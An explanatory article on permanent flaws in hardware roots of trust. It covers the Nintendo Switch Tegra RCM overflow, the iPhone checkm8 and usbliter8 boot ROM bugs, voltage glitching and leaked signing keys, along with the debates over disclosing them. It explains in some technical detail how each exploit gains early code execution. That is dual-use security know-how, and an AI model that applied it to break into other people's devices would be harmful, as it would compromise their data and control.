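# Unpatchable hardware roots of trust in game consoles and phones

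## What is a hardware root of trust, and why can its faults be permanent?

A hardware root of trust is the first code and keys that a phone, games console or other computer relies on when it starts. Each later piece of software runs only after an earlier piece has checked it, but nothing runs before the root to check it. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the root as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a NIST draft finalised in 2018, explains that the root has to be trusted because everything else depends on it working and "its misbehavior cannot be detected".

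Manufacturers usually build this first code and its keys into the chip itself because, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page, malware cannot tamper with functions in hardware. The vendor cannot alter them either, so any flaw in them is permanent. Researchers published one such flaw in the Nintendo Switch in 2018 and others in iPhones in 2019 and 2026. In 2010, researchers also worked out private keys that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software.

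### From power-on to the operating system

According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone's main processor starts by running the boot ROM, a small program in read-only memory that is built into the chip during manufacturing. The boot ROM, which Apple calls SecureROM, contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check that Apple signed the next program, iBoot. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it. Phones with an A9 chip or older have one more small loader between the boot ROM and iBoot. This sequence, in which each stage checks the next one's signature before running it, is called the chain of trust. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that guards passcode checks and data-encryption keys, checks its own software in a similar way.

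The checks rely on code signing. The vendor holds a pair of mathematically linked keys. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a piece of software, and anyone with the public key can verify that signature but cannot make a new one. The vendor can therefore safely put the public key in millions of devices, as long as it keeps the private key to itself. Verification fails if even a single bit of the software changes, so a valid signature shows who approved the software and that nobody has changed it since. Signed software can still have bugs, and vendors often sign buggy code. This is tolerable for the later stages, because the vendor can sign a corrected version and send it out.

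NVIDIA writes the boot ROM for its Tegra chips, one of which runs the Switch, but the company that builds the finished device wants to sign its own software. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes how the chips allow this. The device maker burns a hash of its public key, a 256-bit fingerprint, into the chip's fuses, which are bits that a manufacturer can program only once. At power-on, the boot ROM reads a configuration table and the full public key from ordinary storage. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, the key is genuine, and the boot ROM uses it to check the signatures on the table and then the boot loader. In case a check fails, storage can hold up to 63 spare copies of the table and up to three of the boot loader. If everything passes, the boot ROM locks down its security features, clears its working data and hands over control to the boot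 loader.

That guide covers newer chips for cars, but NVIDIA describes the same combination of boot ROM and write-once fuses for the Jetson TX1, a module that uses the same chip family as the Switch. Until the lock at the end closes, the running code can read data that no later stage is supposed to reach, including protected parts of the boot ROM and secret keys.

Fuses hold some of those secrets. A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* gives the example of a stored value of 1, which can still become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0. Once the manufacturer burns a final "security mode" fuse, the chip blocks nearly all further writes. Besides the public-key hash, which is not secret, the fuses can store a key that decrypts the boot loader. Apple's chips have a key that Apple describes as unique to each device, and a group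 key that Apple's glossary calls "common to every processor in a class". The group key is much more valuable to an attacker because many devices share it.

### The way in for repairs, and for attackers

The boot ROM contains a recovery mode that accepts signed software over USB, for devices whose storage is empty or damaged. This mode is called RCM on Tegra chips and DFU on Apple devices. Apple uses the words "recovery mode" for a later fallback that iBoot runs. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, a post by the console hacking group fail0verflow, describes RCM as a rescue mode for loading a new device's first software and reviving dead devices.

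Recovery mode still checks commands before running them. According to NVIDIA, the boot ROM receives a message, compares the hash of the attached public key with the value in the fuses, verifies the signature, and only then carries out the command. But the boot ROM has to receive and handle data from the cable before it can verify that the data came from the vendor, so any mistake in that handling is exposed to anyone with a cable. The Switch flaw was in RCM, and checkm8, the 2019 iPhone flaw, works through DFU.

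Attackers can also use fault injection, which doesn't require a programming error. They physically disturb a chip so that it computes wrongly or skips a step. The cheap version is voltage glitching, which *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) explains with a signature check. The processor verifies the signature, and the next instruction sends it to an error routine if the verification failed. A voltage drop lasting microseconds or less, at the right moment, can make the processor skip that instruction and continue into the code for approved software despite the failed verification.

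Most glitches fail, but this hardly matters if the attacker can retry quickly. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch that works 1% of the time and can be tried hundreds of times a second is better than one that works 10% of the time but can be tried only three times a second. The survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) lists skipped signature checks and recovered key material among the published results of voltage glitching. In *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, Lu (2019) used the technique to read out the boot ROM of a security-hardened consumer device, and gives low cost as one of its advantages.

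Bittner and colleagues tested whether the Tegra X2, the successor to the Switch's chip, was also vulnerable. They found a loader in its boot ROM that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader does not check signatures, so its only protection is a fuse setting that disables it in shipped chips. By glitching the fuse check, they ran their own code with the highest privileges and read out the protected boot ROM and keys for decrypting later stages. NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed the result for the X2 and earlier chips. It also told the researchers that its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures, but these do not protect the older chips.

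### Why not make the first stage updatable?

Making the boot ROM patchable would let vendors fix its flaws, but it could also let attackers change the code. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists both problems. *CWE-1310*, "Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code", covers flaws in read-only code, which stay in every device already in use. *CWE-1326*, "Missing Immutable Root of Trust in Hardware", applies when the first boot code or its keys can be changed, which lets an attacker run whatever boot code they like.

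A partial solution is to accept changes to the root only after checking them. Regenscheid names this as the usual alternative to making a root immutable, and MITRE calls for secure patching of ROM in its CWE-1326 entry. But some code has to verify the patch's signature before applying it, and that code cannot depend on the patch. If a second piece of code checked the first, it would have the same problem, so some code must always run with no prior check. MITRE accordingly rates patch support as only moderately effective, and warns that some of the hardware set-up or signature verification will always be "not patchable".

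A designer can therefore shrink the part that nobody can correct but cannot eliminate it. Each update route also adds new code, which may have its own bugs, and a new signing key, which someone could steal. One compromise is to store small corrections in fuses. Bittner and colleagues found that the Tegra X2's boot ROM applies such corrections almost as soon as it starts. But fuses hold little data, which limits the size and number of corrections, and fail0verflow wrote that Nintendo could fix the Switch's boot ROM bugs only during manufacturing.

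### Three failures that last

A bug in unchangeable code gives the attacker control at the earliest possible point. Their own program runs in place of the signature check, so they can load a modified operating system with its later checks removed. They can also read any secrets the boot ROM has not yet locked away. fail0verflow claimed that on the Tegra X1 this included all of the device's data and cryptographic keys. The bug does not reveal the vendor's private key, which was never in the device, so the attacker still cannot sign software that an untouched phone or console would accept and has to attack each device separately. Often they also have to repeat the attack after every restart, because the unchanged boot ROM will reject the modified software at the next normal boot. An exploit that must be repeated in this way is called tethered.

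An attacker who has a leaked private key doesn't need a bug in the device. They can sign any code, and every device with the matching public key will run it as the vendor's own at every restart. Regenscheid warns that the holder of a stolen key could sign firmware that damages a machine or plants malware in it, and says that vendors need a way to recover from such a theft. Vendors cannot recover if the public key, or its hash, is in ROM or fuses and the device has no alternative key. NVIDIA's recent Jetson Thor modules accept 16 signing keys, and the device maker can revoke 15 of them, so the damage from one leaked key need not be permanent. A leaked key doesn't decrypt anything by itself, and it works only for the stages that the vendor signs with it.

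A secret extracted from the chip has roughly the reverse effect. The attacker can decrypt firmware, games or stored data, but can't use a decryption key to sign an altered copy of the vendor's code, so the device won't necessarily run one. How far the damage spreads depends on who shares the secret. The Tegra X2 lets device makers send encrypted fuse data to a factory they do not trust, and Bittner and colleagues report that NVIDIA can assign 63 keys for this feature, one per company. Those keys are in the boot ROM. If the ROM is the same in every X2, as one would expect, opening a single chip exposes every company's keys, and nobody can change them afterwards.

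An attacker who can read a device's secrets can sometimes use them to control it. Nintendo's New 3DS, a 2014 handheld console, kept some of its firmware keys in ordinary storage, encrypted with a key derived from a secret unique to each console. In *Keyshuffling Attack for Persistent Early Code Execution*, McClintic, Maloney and colleagues (2018) extracted a hash of that secret, which let them decrypt the stored keys and substitute one of their own choosing. The console then decrypted Nintendo's correctly signed firmware with the wrong key and ran the resulting gibberish, which began with a jump to a place in memory where they had put their own code. Their control survived restarts, and they never had Nintendo's private key. The attack also relied on the console failing to verify the substituted key and leaving rejected firmware in memory, and it required each console's own secret to write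 to its key store.

### What "unpatchable" means, and for whom

In a 2019 notice on checkm8 for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion write that no firmware update can correct the SecureROM. Only replacing the device with one that has a different chip guarantees immunity. They also list limits that are easy to overlook when the flaw is called permanent. The attacker needs the phone in hand, plugged into a computer and in DFU mode, and a restart undoes the changes. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker cannot get the information that the Secure Enclave protects.

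An "unpatchable" fault stays in the code or key of each device already sold for as long as the device exists. The vendor may still be able to limit what an attacker gains, through other parts of the chip or through software that it can update, and it can correct the next batch of chips. HCD-iTC's *HCD0010*, a ruling on security requirements for printers and copiers, defines "immutable" narrowly, as unchangeable in the field by means that the manufacturer intended, and glitching is not one of those means.

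The severity of a permanent fault also depends on what access an attacker needs. Exploiting a recovery-mode flaw requires a cable, and glitching also requires soldering, so neither can be used to attack phones en masse over the internet. On the Switch, fail0verflow noted that software that has already taken over the kernel can send the console into RCM, but the exploit itself must still come from another machine over USB. Files signed with a leaked key, however, can be sent over a network, although the attacker must still get the device to install them.

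The person attacking a games console is usually its owner. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019), which describes attacks on the researchers' own consoles, lists what console makers are defending: revenue from media and advertising, intellectual property, and users' personal and payment data. Most of these assets belong to the vendor, which has to protect them from the person who bought the console. An owner has unlimited time, can open the case, can ruin a unit and buy another, and knows any passcode. Owners' aims vary, and some have no interest in piracy. fail0verflow wanted to run Linux and home-made programs, and had held back earlier exploits for fear that people would use them mainly for piracy. Repeating a tethered exploit at every start is only a nuisance to such people.

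A thief with a stolen phone, or a police laboratory with a seized one, has a harder job than an owner does. They have only one device, which is probably locked, and they cannot risk destroying it. They want the owner's data, but controlling the main processor does not by itself reveal the passcode. A boot ROM flaw that gives an owner nearly everything they want can therefore give a thief very little.

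Some attackers fit neither description. The Tegra X2 went into driver-assistance units and car infotainment systems, and Bittner and colleagues describe an attacker who gets temporary access to the hardware and leaves a small implant behind. The implant repeats the glitch whenever the attacker needs it, so an attack that normally requires a person at a workbench can run while someone else is driving the vehicle.

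## What went wrong in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM?

The Switch runs on NVIDIA's Tegra X1, and the boot ROM in that chip could copy far more data than it had room for. Katherine Temkin, a member of the console hacking group ReSwitched, published the flaw (CVE-2018-6242) in April 2018 under the name Fusée Gelée. fail0verflow's ShofEL2, released at almost the same time, exploits the same bug. According to Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), the bug affects Tegra chips released before the Tegra X2. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) reported that the Tegra X1 was also in Google's Pixel C tablet and NVIDIA's Shield media box. Nintendo had already shipped more than 14.8 million Switch consoles, according to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*.

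### A request with a two-byte answer

The flaw is in RCM, the chip's recovery mode. A Tegra chip enters RCM if it finds no valid boot loader in storage, if someone holds down a certain combination of buttons at power-on, or if software selected RCM before a restart. A computer connected by cable then sends a command, which carries the signature, and a payload, which is the program for the chip to run.

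Temkin reconstructed the boot ROM's code from a copy extracted from a Tegra X1, and found that the ROM stores the command and the payload in memory before it checks the signature. Before that check, it verifies only that the stated length is acceptable. The payload can be almost 200 kilobytes, so anyone with a cable can fill a large part of the chip's working memory with any data they choose. Storing unverified data isn't a mistake in itself, because the data does nothing until the processor runs it.

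While the payload arrives, the chip must also answer the routine requests that every USB device handles. One is for the status of an "endpoint", one of the channels in the USB connection, and the correct answer is two bytes long. Each request has a 16-bit length field for the most data the computer will accept, up to 65,535 bytes. The USB standard requires the device to send that amount or the amount it has, whichever is less.

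The boot ROM correctly set the length of its reply to two bytes when a computer requested the status of the whole device, but for the status of an endpoint, it used whatever length the computer had requested. It then copied that many bytes into a small buffer, starting with the two-byte status and continuing into the memory after it. The code has a line that shortens a reply to the requested length, but this line runs after the copy, and in the faulty case it compares the requested length with itself. Temkin found the same error in the handling of two other requests.

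Whether such an overflow gives an attacker control depends on what lies next to the buffer. A running program keeps its short-lived data in a region called the stack, along with return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue once it finishes the current routine. On the Tegra X1, the payload began exactly where the stack ended, so an overlong copy read a little of the stack and then the attacker's data. The buffer was lower in memory than the stack, so a long enough copy wrote past the buffer and over the stack. The attacker's data replaced the return addresses, and the processor jumped to the unverified payload.

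### Why one missing check was enough

Programmers have long had defences that make an overflow like this harder to exploit. Temkin names three that the boot ROM lacked:

- A stack canary is a value that a program places near a return address and checks before using that address. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the canary too, and the program stops.
- Memory protection marks some regions as data, which the processor then refuses to run as code. In the boot ROM, the processor could read, write and run everything in the stack and the attacker's buffers.
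- Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data in different places each time it starts, so the attacker doesn't know where to send the processor. The boot ROM always used the same places.

She guesses that the designers left out protections such as canaries to keep the code simple and save scarce memory. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues, who found the bug independently, point out that no operating system is running yet to enforce memory protection, and compare the flaw to the buffer overflows of the 1990s. The Switch's operating system had ASLR and non-executable memory and isolated programs from one another, but this made no difference here because the boot ROM runs first.

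Canaries and ASLR might not have protected the console. An affected chip also sends the surplus data back to the computer, which is how Temkin suggests testing for the flaw. An attacker could probably have used a moderately long request to read the canary and the addresses, then a longer one to overwrite them. Non-executable memory would have been a bigger obstacle, because it would have forced the attacker to build a program from fragments of the boot ROM's own code. Checking the length properly would have been much simpler than adding any of these defenses.

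The flaw was worse because the overflow diverts the processor before the boot ROM locks away its protected code and the keys in the fuses. One of those keys is a 128-bit key called the SBK, according to *Fuses*, a page on Switchbrew, a wiki that console hackers maintain. Once the start-up code has set a certain switch, reading the SBK returns only ones until the next reset. An attacker who gets in through RCM takes control before the switch is set.

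The boot ROM runs on a small processor that starts before the main one. An attacker who controls the small processor can load any program onto the main processor, with more privileges than the operating system has. Temkin's demonstration for the Switch only printed information from the fuses and the protected boot ROM on the console's screen.

### What the attacker still needs

An attacker needs physical access to the USB port and a way to force the device into RCM, according to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) adds that the attack works only at power-up. An owner can easily meet these conditions. The hacker plutooo recalls in *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC* that "any kid" could do it with a USB cable and some aluminium foil pushed into the rail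 that holds the controller. The computer used for the attack was a bigger obstacle than the console, because many USB drivers don't allow the very long requests the attack needs. Temkin's first tool worked on macOS and some Linux machines, but Windows would have needed an additional driver.

The exploit is also tethered, so the owner must repeat it at every startup, but it changes nothing in the console's storage. fail0verflow presented this as an advantage, since an owner could start Linux from a memory card and later return to Nintendo's system without leaving a trace that the existing software could detect.

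Extracted secrets gave attackers lasting control of the New 3DS, but not of the Switch. The Switch's first boot loader had a similar weakness. It did not check one of the keys it used to decrypt the next stage, and someone who had extracted the SBK could forge that key. But the loader checked a few properties of the decrypted result. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws* estimates that finding a useful key would take at least about 2<sup>80</sup> attempts, which rules out the attack in practice.

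### Why sold consoles could not be corrected

The Tegra X1, like the X2, can apply small boot ROM corrections, called ipatches, that are stored in its fuses. In a set that Switchbrew decoded from a later Switch chip, an ipatch typically replaces a single boot ROM instruction, often with a jump to a short routine that is also stored in the fuses. On corrected Switch units, an ipatch makes up for the missing length check by clearing the top eight bits of the length field, so a computer can't request more than 255 bytes.

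But the factory burns one more fuse when it finishes a device, and this "production" fuse blocks access to the fuses that hold ipatches. Temkin's report proposes no solution for devices that customers already owned, and recommends telling people about the problem so they can switch to another device if possible.

Nintendo can still burn some fuses in a console after it has been sold, because the production fuse leaves a small reserved group writable. The Switch's boot loader burns bits in this group after certain updates so that the owner can't go back to older firmware. The fuses for ipatches are outside the group, so Nintendo can't burn them in a console it has already sold.

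The production fuse kept NVIDIA's correction out of consoles already sold, but it also limited what attackers could do with an early mistake by Nintendo. Before firmware 3.0.0, according to Switchbrew, the boot loader did not disable fuse programming during a normal start. An attacker who had already broken into the most privileged software could therefore burn fuses, but the production fuse restricted them to the reserved group.

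### A different boot ROM bug had already given up a key

In 2017, before Fusée Gelée, the hackers plutooo and Derrek broke this boot ROM through a bug in the code that wakes the Switch from sleep. This let them extract the SBK, which plutooo calls the console's root key. They started from a flaw in WebKit, the engine of the console's hidden web browser, and chained further exploits to reach the boot ROM.

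When the Switch goes into deep sleep, most of the chip loses power. When the console wakes, the boot ROM runs again but restores the saved system state instead of starting from scratch. If an attacker can tamper with that state before the console falls asleep, the boot ROM will process the attacker's data on waking. plutooo doesn't identify the bug more precisely, but the Switchbrew wiki lists one from 2017 that would fit. The saved settings for the memory chips included addresses and values, and the boot ROM wrote those values to those addresses without checking either. The wiki credits the discovery to multiple people working independently.

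The bug in the wake-up code is as permanent as the one in RCM, but to exploit it an attacker must first take over much of the running system, which Nintendo can patch. According to Switchbrew, firmware 2.0.0, 6.0.0 and 8.0.0 each closed a way of gaining control just before the console sleeps. Nintendo can't block access to the RCM bug this way, because an attacker can reach RCM with buttons and a cable, without using any of Nintendo's software.

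An update also couldn't replace the key that plutooo and Derrek had extracted, because the key was stored in the fuses. Nintendo responded in November 2018 with firmware 6.2.0, which brought in new keys from another part of the chip.

### Many finders and a leak

By early 2018, quite a few people had found the RCM bug. Switchbrew dates the discovery to January and credits fail0verflow and a hacker called shuffle2 with finding it first. It lists Temkin and ReSwitched, two other hackers, a team of three and "many others" as independent finders. Packet Storm suggests that hackers were using something similar as early as September 2017, when they worked out how to unlock a copy of NES Golf hidden on every Switch. If Switchbrew's date is right, they may have used another bug, such as the one in the wake-up code.

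Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues write that their search began with a tweet in which fail0verflow showed off an exploit that worked from power-on. The picture didn't show the console's USB port, and they took this, deliberate or not, as a hint that the flaw involved USB. They bought a publicly sold development kit with the same chip and used voltage glitching to read out its boot ROM. Then they began to write an emulator, a program that imitates the chip on an ordinary computer. They had planned to feed random input to the emulated RCM for a long time, but they found the bug during a quick first read of the USB code. One lesson they draw is that announcing an exploit is "as good as publishing it".

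They had been studying the Tegra X1 since about August 2016, months before the Switch went on sale, but a non-disclosure agreement still prevented them from describing this work. They complain that such terms harm security and that at least one major vendor has abused such terms. Readers can't judge the accusation without the details, which the agreement also covers.

fail0verflow chose to report the bug to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and gave the company 90 days. The deadline was 25 April 2018. Temkin reported it to NVIDIA and planned to publish on 15 June, or earlier if another group released the flaw first. She told The Register that NVIDIA had agreed to this condition. According to Kotaku, she also wrote that NVIDIA and other vendors, including Nintendo, had received notice before publication.

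Meanwhile Team Xecuter, a group that sells modchips (add-on hardware for getting around a console's protections), had announced a product for the Switch. Anyone who knew about the bug now had to consider that it might first become public through a commercial product.

Neither release kept to its planned date. On 23 April, two days before fail0verflow's deadline, somebody leaked the bug. Temkin published her report and a working demonstration within about a day. fail0verflow first said it would wait for the deadline, according to Packet Storm, but then released ShofEL2 with a Linux loader and a remark that it had found the bug first. Accounts differ on what leaked. fail0verflow wrote that someone had published the bug itself, while hotgameznews' *Switch hacked* (2018), a repost on a gaming blog, describes a complete copy of the boot ROM. The difference matters little in practice, because Roussel-Tarbouriech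 and colleagues found the bug quickly once they had such a copy.

### Was it right to publish?

Researchers usually delay disclosing a flaw so that the vendor can patch it before attackers learn of it. The Switches already sold could never be patched, so a delay could only allow time to fix the chips NVIDIA had yet to make and to warn the companies that used the old ones. Temkin thought she had allowed enough time for both.

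fail0verflow considered the bug so obvious that someone was bound to release it. At best that would be another group of hobbyists, and at worst "a certain piracy modchip team". By going first, the group wanted to set itself apart from the pirates.

In her report, Temkin mainly argued that other groups seemed to have the exploit already, and that prompt publication would narrow the gap in knowledge between them and the public, so that users could judge the risk to themselves. After the leak, she told The Register that an unpatchable flaw changes the usual disclosure timetable once anyone has shared it, even on an underground forum, because malicious people can then build on it while everyone else is unaware of it. She also objected to Team Xecuter for endorsing piracy and for trying to profit by keeping the information to a few people.

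The argument about informed users is weaker for the Switch than for other Tegra devices. Switch owners had little to fear from an attack that requires physical access and a cable, and advice to move to another device is not very useful to someone who owns many Switch games. The argument made more sense for people who kept private data on a Tegra tablet and for companies that had built the chip into their products. fail0verflow and Temkin also had something to gain from publishing. fail0verflow could show Linux running on the Switch, and Temkin was working on Atmosphère, a modified Switch firmware that owners could install through Fusée Gelée. Neither release could stop pirates from using it.

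Still, more secrecy would probably have achieved little. The bug was in millions of consoles and in a development kit that anyone could buy, several groups had found it within months, and one of the people who had it was about to start charging for it. Keeping quiet until June would have given NVIDIA and Nintendo at most a few more weeks to correct new units, and the leak had already removed most of the benefit of waiting.

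Publication had at least one benefit unrelated to games. RCM accepts only signed messages, and only the manufacturer has the key, so an owner whose device loses its boot loader normally can't repair it. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022) describes using a tool from ReSwitched to get past the signature check and repair a dead NVIDIA media box. NVIDIA had reserved that repair for its own factories.

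## What went wrong in the iPhone's boot ROM?

Two flaws in Apple's boot ROMs have become public since the Switch's and, like it, involve USB data that arrives in recovery mode. A hacker using the name axi0mX released checkm8 in September 2019. It affects chips from the A5 to the A11, found in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The security research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which affects the A12 and A13, on 18 June 2026. Public boot ROM exploits therefore exist for every iPhone from the 4S to the iPhone 11 series, and Apple cannot fix the flaws with an update.

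The Switch's boot ROM copied too much data. In both iPhone flaws, the main problem is that the chip writes data from the cable to the wrong place in memory.

### checkm8: a pointer to freed memory

Luca Todesco, a security researcher who helped turn checkm8 into a jailbreak (a modification that removes Apple's limits on what a phone can run), explained the bug in a talk, *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates* (Todesco, 2019). When an iPhone enters DFU, the boot ROM starts its USB code and sets aside a temporary buffer for incoming data. The computer begins each transfer with a short "setup" packet that gives the length of the data to follow. The boot ROM then stores a pointer to the buffer (its address in memory) in a global variable. Whenever data arrives, the USB code writes it to that address.

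After the last packet, the boot ROM moves the data to the area from which it will load the new software and resets its variables. When the phone leaves DFU, the boot ROM shuts down the USB code and frees the buffer so that its memory can be reused.

The boot ROM fails to clear the pointer when it frees the buffer. Normally this is harmless, because the boot ROM has already reset its variables at the end of the transfer. But a computer can announce some data, stop before sending all of it, and make the phone leave DFU. The phone has nothing valid to start, so it enters DFU again with the old pointer still in place. If more data then arrives for the unfinished transfer, the boot ROM writes it to the old address, even if that memory now holds something else. Programmers call this kind of bug a use-after-free. As on the Switch, the write happens before the boot ROM checks any signature.

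### Why one bug wasn't enough

According to Todesco, triggering this bug has no effect on most iPhones. The boot ROM does the same few things in the same order every time it enters DFU, so it puts the new buffer exactly where the old one was, and the old pointer happens to be correct. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to change the memory layout between one round of DFU and the next.

The A8 and A9 chips have another bug that does this for the attacker. Each time a computer aborts DFU, the boot ROM fails to free a task structure, a record it uses to pause and resume one of its routines. The leftover record shifts everything that comes after it, so the old pointer now points to the record of a live task. Two hackers, littlelailo and Siguza, worked out how to use this to add a fake task, which the boot ROM would later run.

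axi0mX found a way to attack other chips through a different leak. The boot ROM marks the end of some USB replies with an empty packet. If the USB code shuts down before sending that packet, it never frees the small piece of memory involved. On the A10 and A11, the attacker can choose which requests leave such a piece behind. The boot ROM always places new data in the smallest gap that is big enough, so a few well-chosen leftovers determine where the next buffer goes. The old pointer can then land on the record of a pending USB request, which includes the address of the routine to run when the request ends. By overwriting that address, the attacker gains control of the processor. The A7 leaks a piece for every pending request, so there the attacker has to fill nearly all the available memory and leave one gap of the right size.

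An analysis on Habr, a technology site, shows how predictable this layout is. It simulated the boot ROM's memory use on an ordinary computer, and the calculated positions matched those later read from an iPhone 7. The fixed layout had hidden the bug on most chips, but once someone found a way to disturb it, they could use the same regularity to predict where everything would be.

The iPhone 7's boot ROM also had non-executable memory, which the Switch's lacked, so the attackers could redirect the processor but could not immediately run their own program. According to Habr, checkm8 gets around this by calling a series of short routines already in the boot ROM, which together switch the protection off.

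### Who found it, and how it came out

According to Habr, axi0mX found the bug in the summer of 2018 while "patch diffing" a test version of iOS 12, which means comparing it with the previous version to find changes, since these are often security fixes. He was looking at iBoot, which shares most of its code with the boot ROM, including the USB code. Apple seems to have fixed the bug in iBoot, which it could update, and axi0mX apparently used that fix to find the same bug in the boot ROM, which Apple couldn't update. Vendors that share code have no good way to avoid this, since leaving iBoot unfixed would have been worse.

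axi0mX published a working exploit on 27 September 2019, more than a year after he had found the bug. On the same day littlelailo said that he had found it in March. His own description, littlelailo's *Apple Bootrom Bug*, bears the date 31 May 2019 and explains the same uncleared pointer, with an attack for the A8. He writes that the bug was in every boot ROM he had looked at. His method needed extra hardware, because most computers' USB software won't leave a transfer half finished. He and Siguza used an Arduino, a small hobbyist circuit board, with an add-on that let them control every packet. axi0mX instead got an ordinary Mac to cancel transfers partway through, which didn't always work but could be tried again until it did.

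That difference probably mattered as much as the bug itself in determining how many people could use it. axi0mX's *ipwndfu* (2017), the tool to which he added checkm8, needs only a computer and a cable. According to its documentation, the flaw affects "hundreds of millions of iOS devices", but the exploit is unreliable and may need several attempts. The tool supported nine chips, with eleven more listed for later. Hatleback and colleagues, who catalogued the flaw as CVE-2019-8900, noted that these chips were also in some iPads, Apple Watches, iPod Touches and Apple TVs.

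Apple had already fixed the flaw in the A12 and A13 chips by the time of the release. But the security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which has an A11, and urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a phone with an A12 or later chip.

### What checkm8 allowed

axi0mX described his release as a tool for researchers and not yet a jailbreak. It let people copy out the boot ROM, decrypt Apple's firmware using the group key inside the chip, and switch the phone into a debugging mode. Habr's writers thought the debugging mode was the most interesting of these. Until then, researchers who wanted it had to find a prototype iPhone, which was extremely hard to get, or pay for specialist services.

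The exploit leaves a small program in the phone's working memory. The program intercepts USB requests, answers those that carry a special marker, and passes the rest to Apple's code. A researcher can use it to read and write memory or run any routine in the boot ROM.

checkm8 does not turn off the signature check by itself, but its users can do so with these abilities. They cannot alter the boot ROM, so they copy a piece of it into ordinary memory, remove the check from the copy, and change the processor's address tables so that it runs the copy in place of the original. The code in the chip stays exactly as Apple made it, but until the next restart the phone no longer runs all of it. Software without Apple's signature then loads just as signed software would, even with Apple's own restore program.

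A jailbreak needs more than this, because each later stage of the chain of trust still makes its own checks. Todesco describes how the checkra1n team, which included axi0mX, littlelailo, Siguza and people from the phone-forensics company Cellebrite, got around these checks. At the end of each boot stage, a short piece of code clears away the old stage, resets the processor and jumps to the new one. The team altered this code so that their own program survived each handover and ran again at the next. They used the last handover to modify the kernel after iBoot had loaded it but before it started.

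At that moment the kernel is just data in memory. Apple's protections against changes to a running kernel have not yet started, so Todesco calls them "non-issues". To make the result usable, the team still had to write code that searches each version of the kernel for the places to change, so that they didn't have to record those places for every combination of phone and iOS version. They also wrote their own substitute for a piece of Apple's system software, which they didn't want to distribute for copyright reasons.

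The exploit works on an affected phone whatever version of iOS is installed, because it runs before iOS starts. The Secure Enclave still protects the owner's encrypted data, which limits what the exploit can reach.

### usbliter8: a subtraction that doesn't match

The A12 does not have the checkm8 bug, but its USB hardware has another. *Introducing usbliter8* (Paradigm Shift, 2026) traces it to the USB controller, a Synopsys-designed circuit that receives packets from the cable. The controller uses direct memory access, which means it writes incoming packets to memory without involving the processor. The boot ROM only has to put the address of a buffer into one of the controller's registers. The controller increases that address as packets arrive, so the same register holds first the buffer's starting address and then the current write position.

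The buffer has room for three setup packets. When a fourth arrives, the controller should return to the start of the buffer and overwrite the first. But instead of looking up where the buffer starts, it subtracts 24 from its current position. The USB standard says that a setup packet is always 8 bytes long, and in that case the sum works:

- Three normal packets move the position forward by 3 × 8 = 24 bytes. The controller then moves it back by 24, and it is at the start again.
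- Three short packets, which the controller stores as 4 bytes each, move the position forward by only 3 × 4 = 12 bytes. The controller still moves it back by 24, so it ends up 12 bytes before the start.

The controller accepts the short packets even though they break the standard. Each further group of three packets moves the write position back another 12 bytes, so after ten groups it is 120 bytes before the buffer. A computer can keep sending these groups until the write position reaches something valuable in memory. Programmers call this a buffer underflow because the data lands before the buffer.

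Paradigm Shift believes the mistake is in the controller itself and could be present in many other devices. But it is harmless unless the surrounding software also lets an attacker exploit it, which is why only a few Apple chips are affected.

### Why the chips on either side escape

The A11 is older than the A12 and vulnerable to checkm8, but usbliter8 doesn't work on it. The A11's USB software resets the address to the start of the buffer after every packet, so errors in the controller's arithmetic can't build up. The software on the A12 and A13 leaves the address to the controller.

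Apple's chips also have a unit called DART, which can restrict the parts of memory that a component such as the USB controller may write to. The boot ROMs of the A12 and A13 run it in "bypass mode", so it restricts nothing. According to Paradigm Shift, the A14 and later chips "appear to configure the DART correctly", which would make the bug unexploitable there. Newer controllers may therefore still do the faulty subtraction, with DART stopping the stray data from reaching anything important. The firm is less certain of this claim than of its claim about the A11, which it says it has confirmed.

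A14 devices went on sale in 2020, so Apple had apparently closed this route almost six years before anyone published it. Apple had also fixed checkm8 in new chips at least a year before the exploit's release. The sources don't show whether Apple knew about the controller's bug or tightened DART as a general precaution.

In 2019, Trail of Bits advised people to move to newer phones to escape checkm8, but those who bought an A12 or A13 phone got a chip with another permanent flaw. The advice was still reasonable, because it protected them from an exploit that anyone could download, and their new phones had no public equivalent for nearly seven years. Paradigm Shift now gives much the same advice, one generation later.

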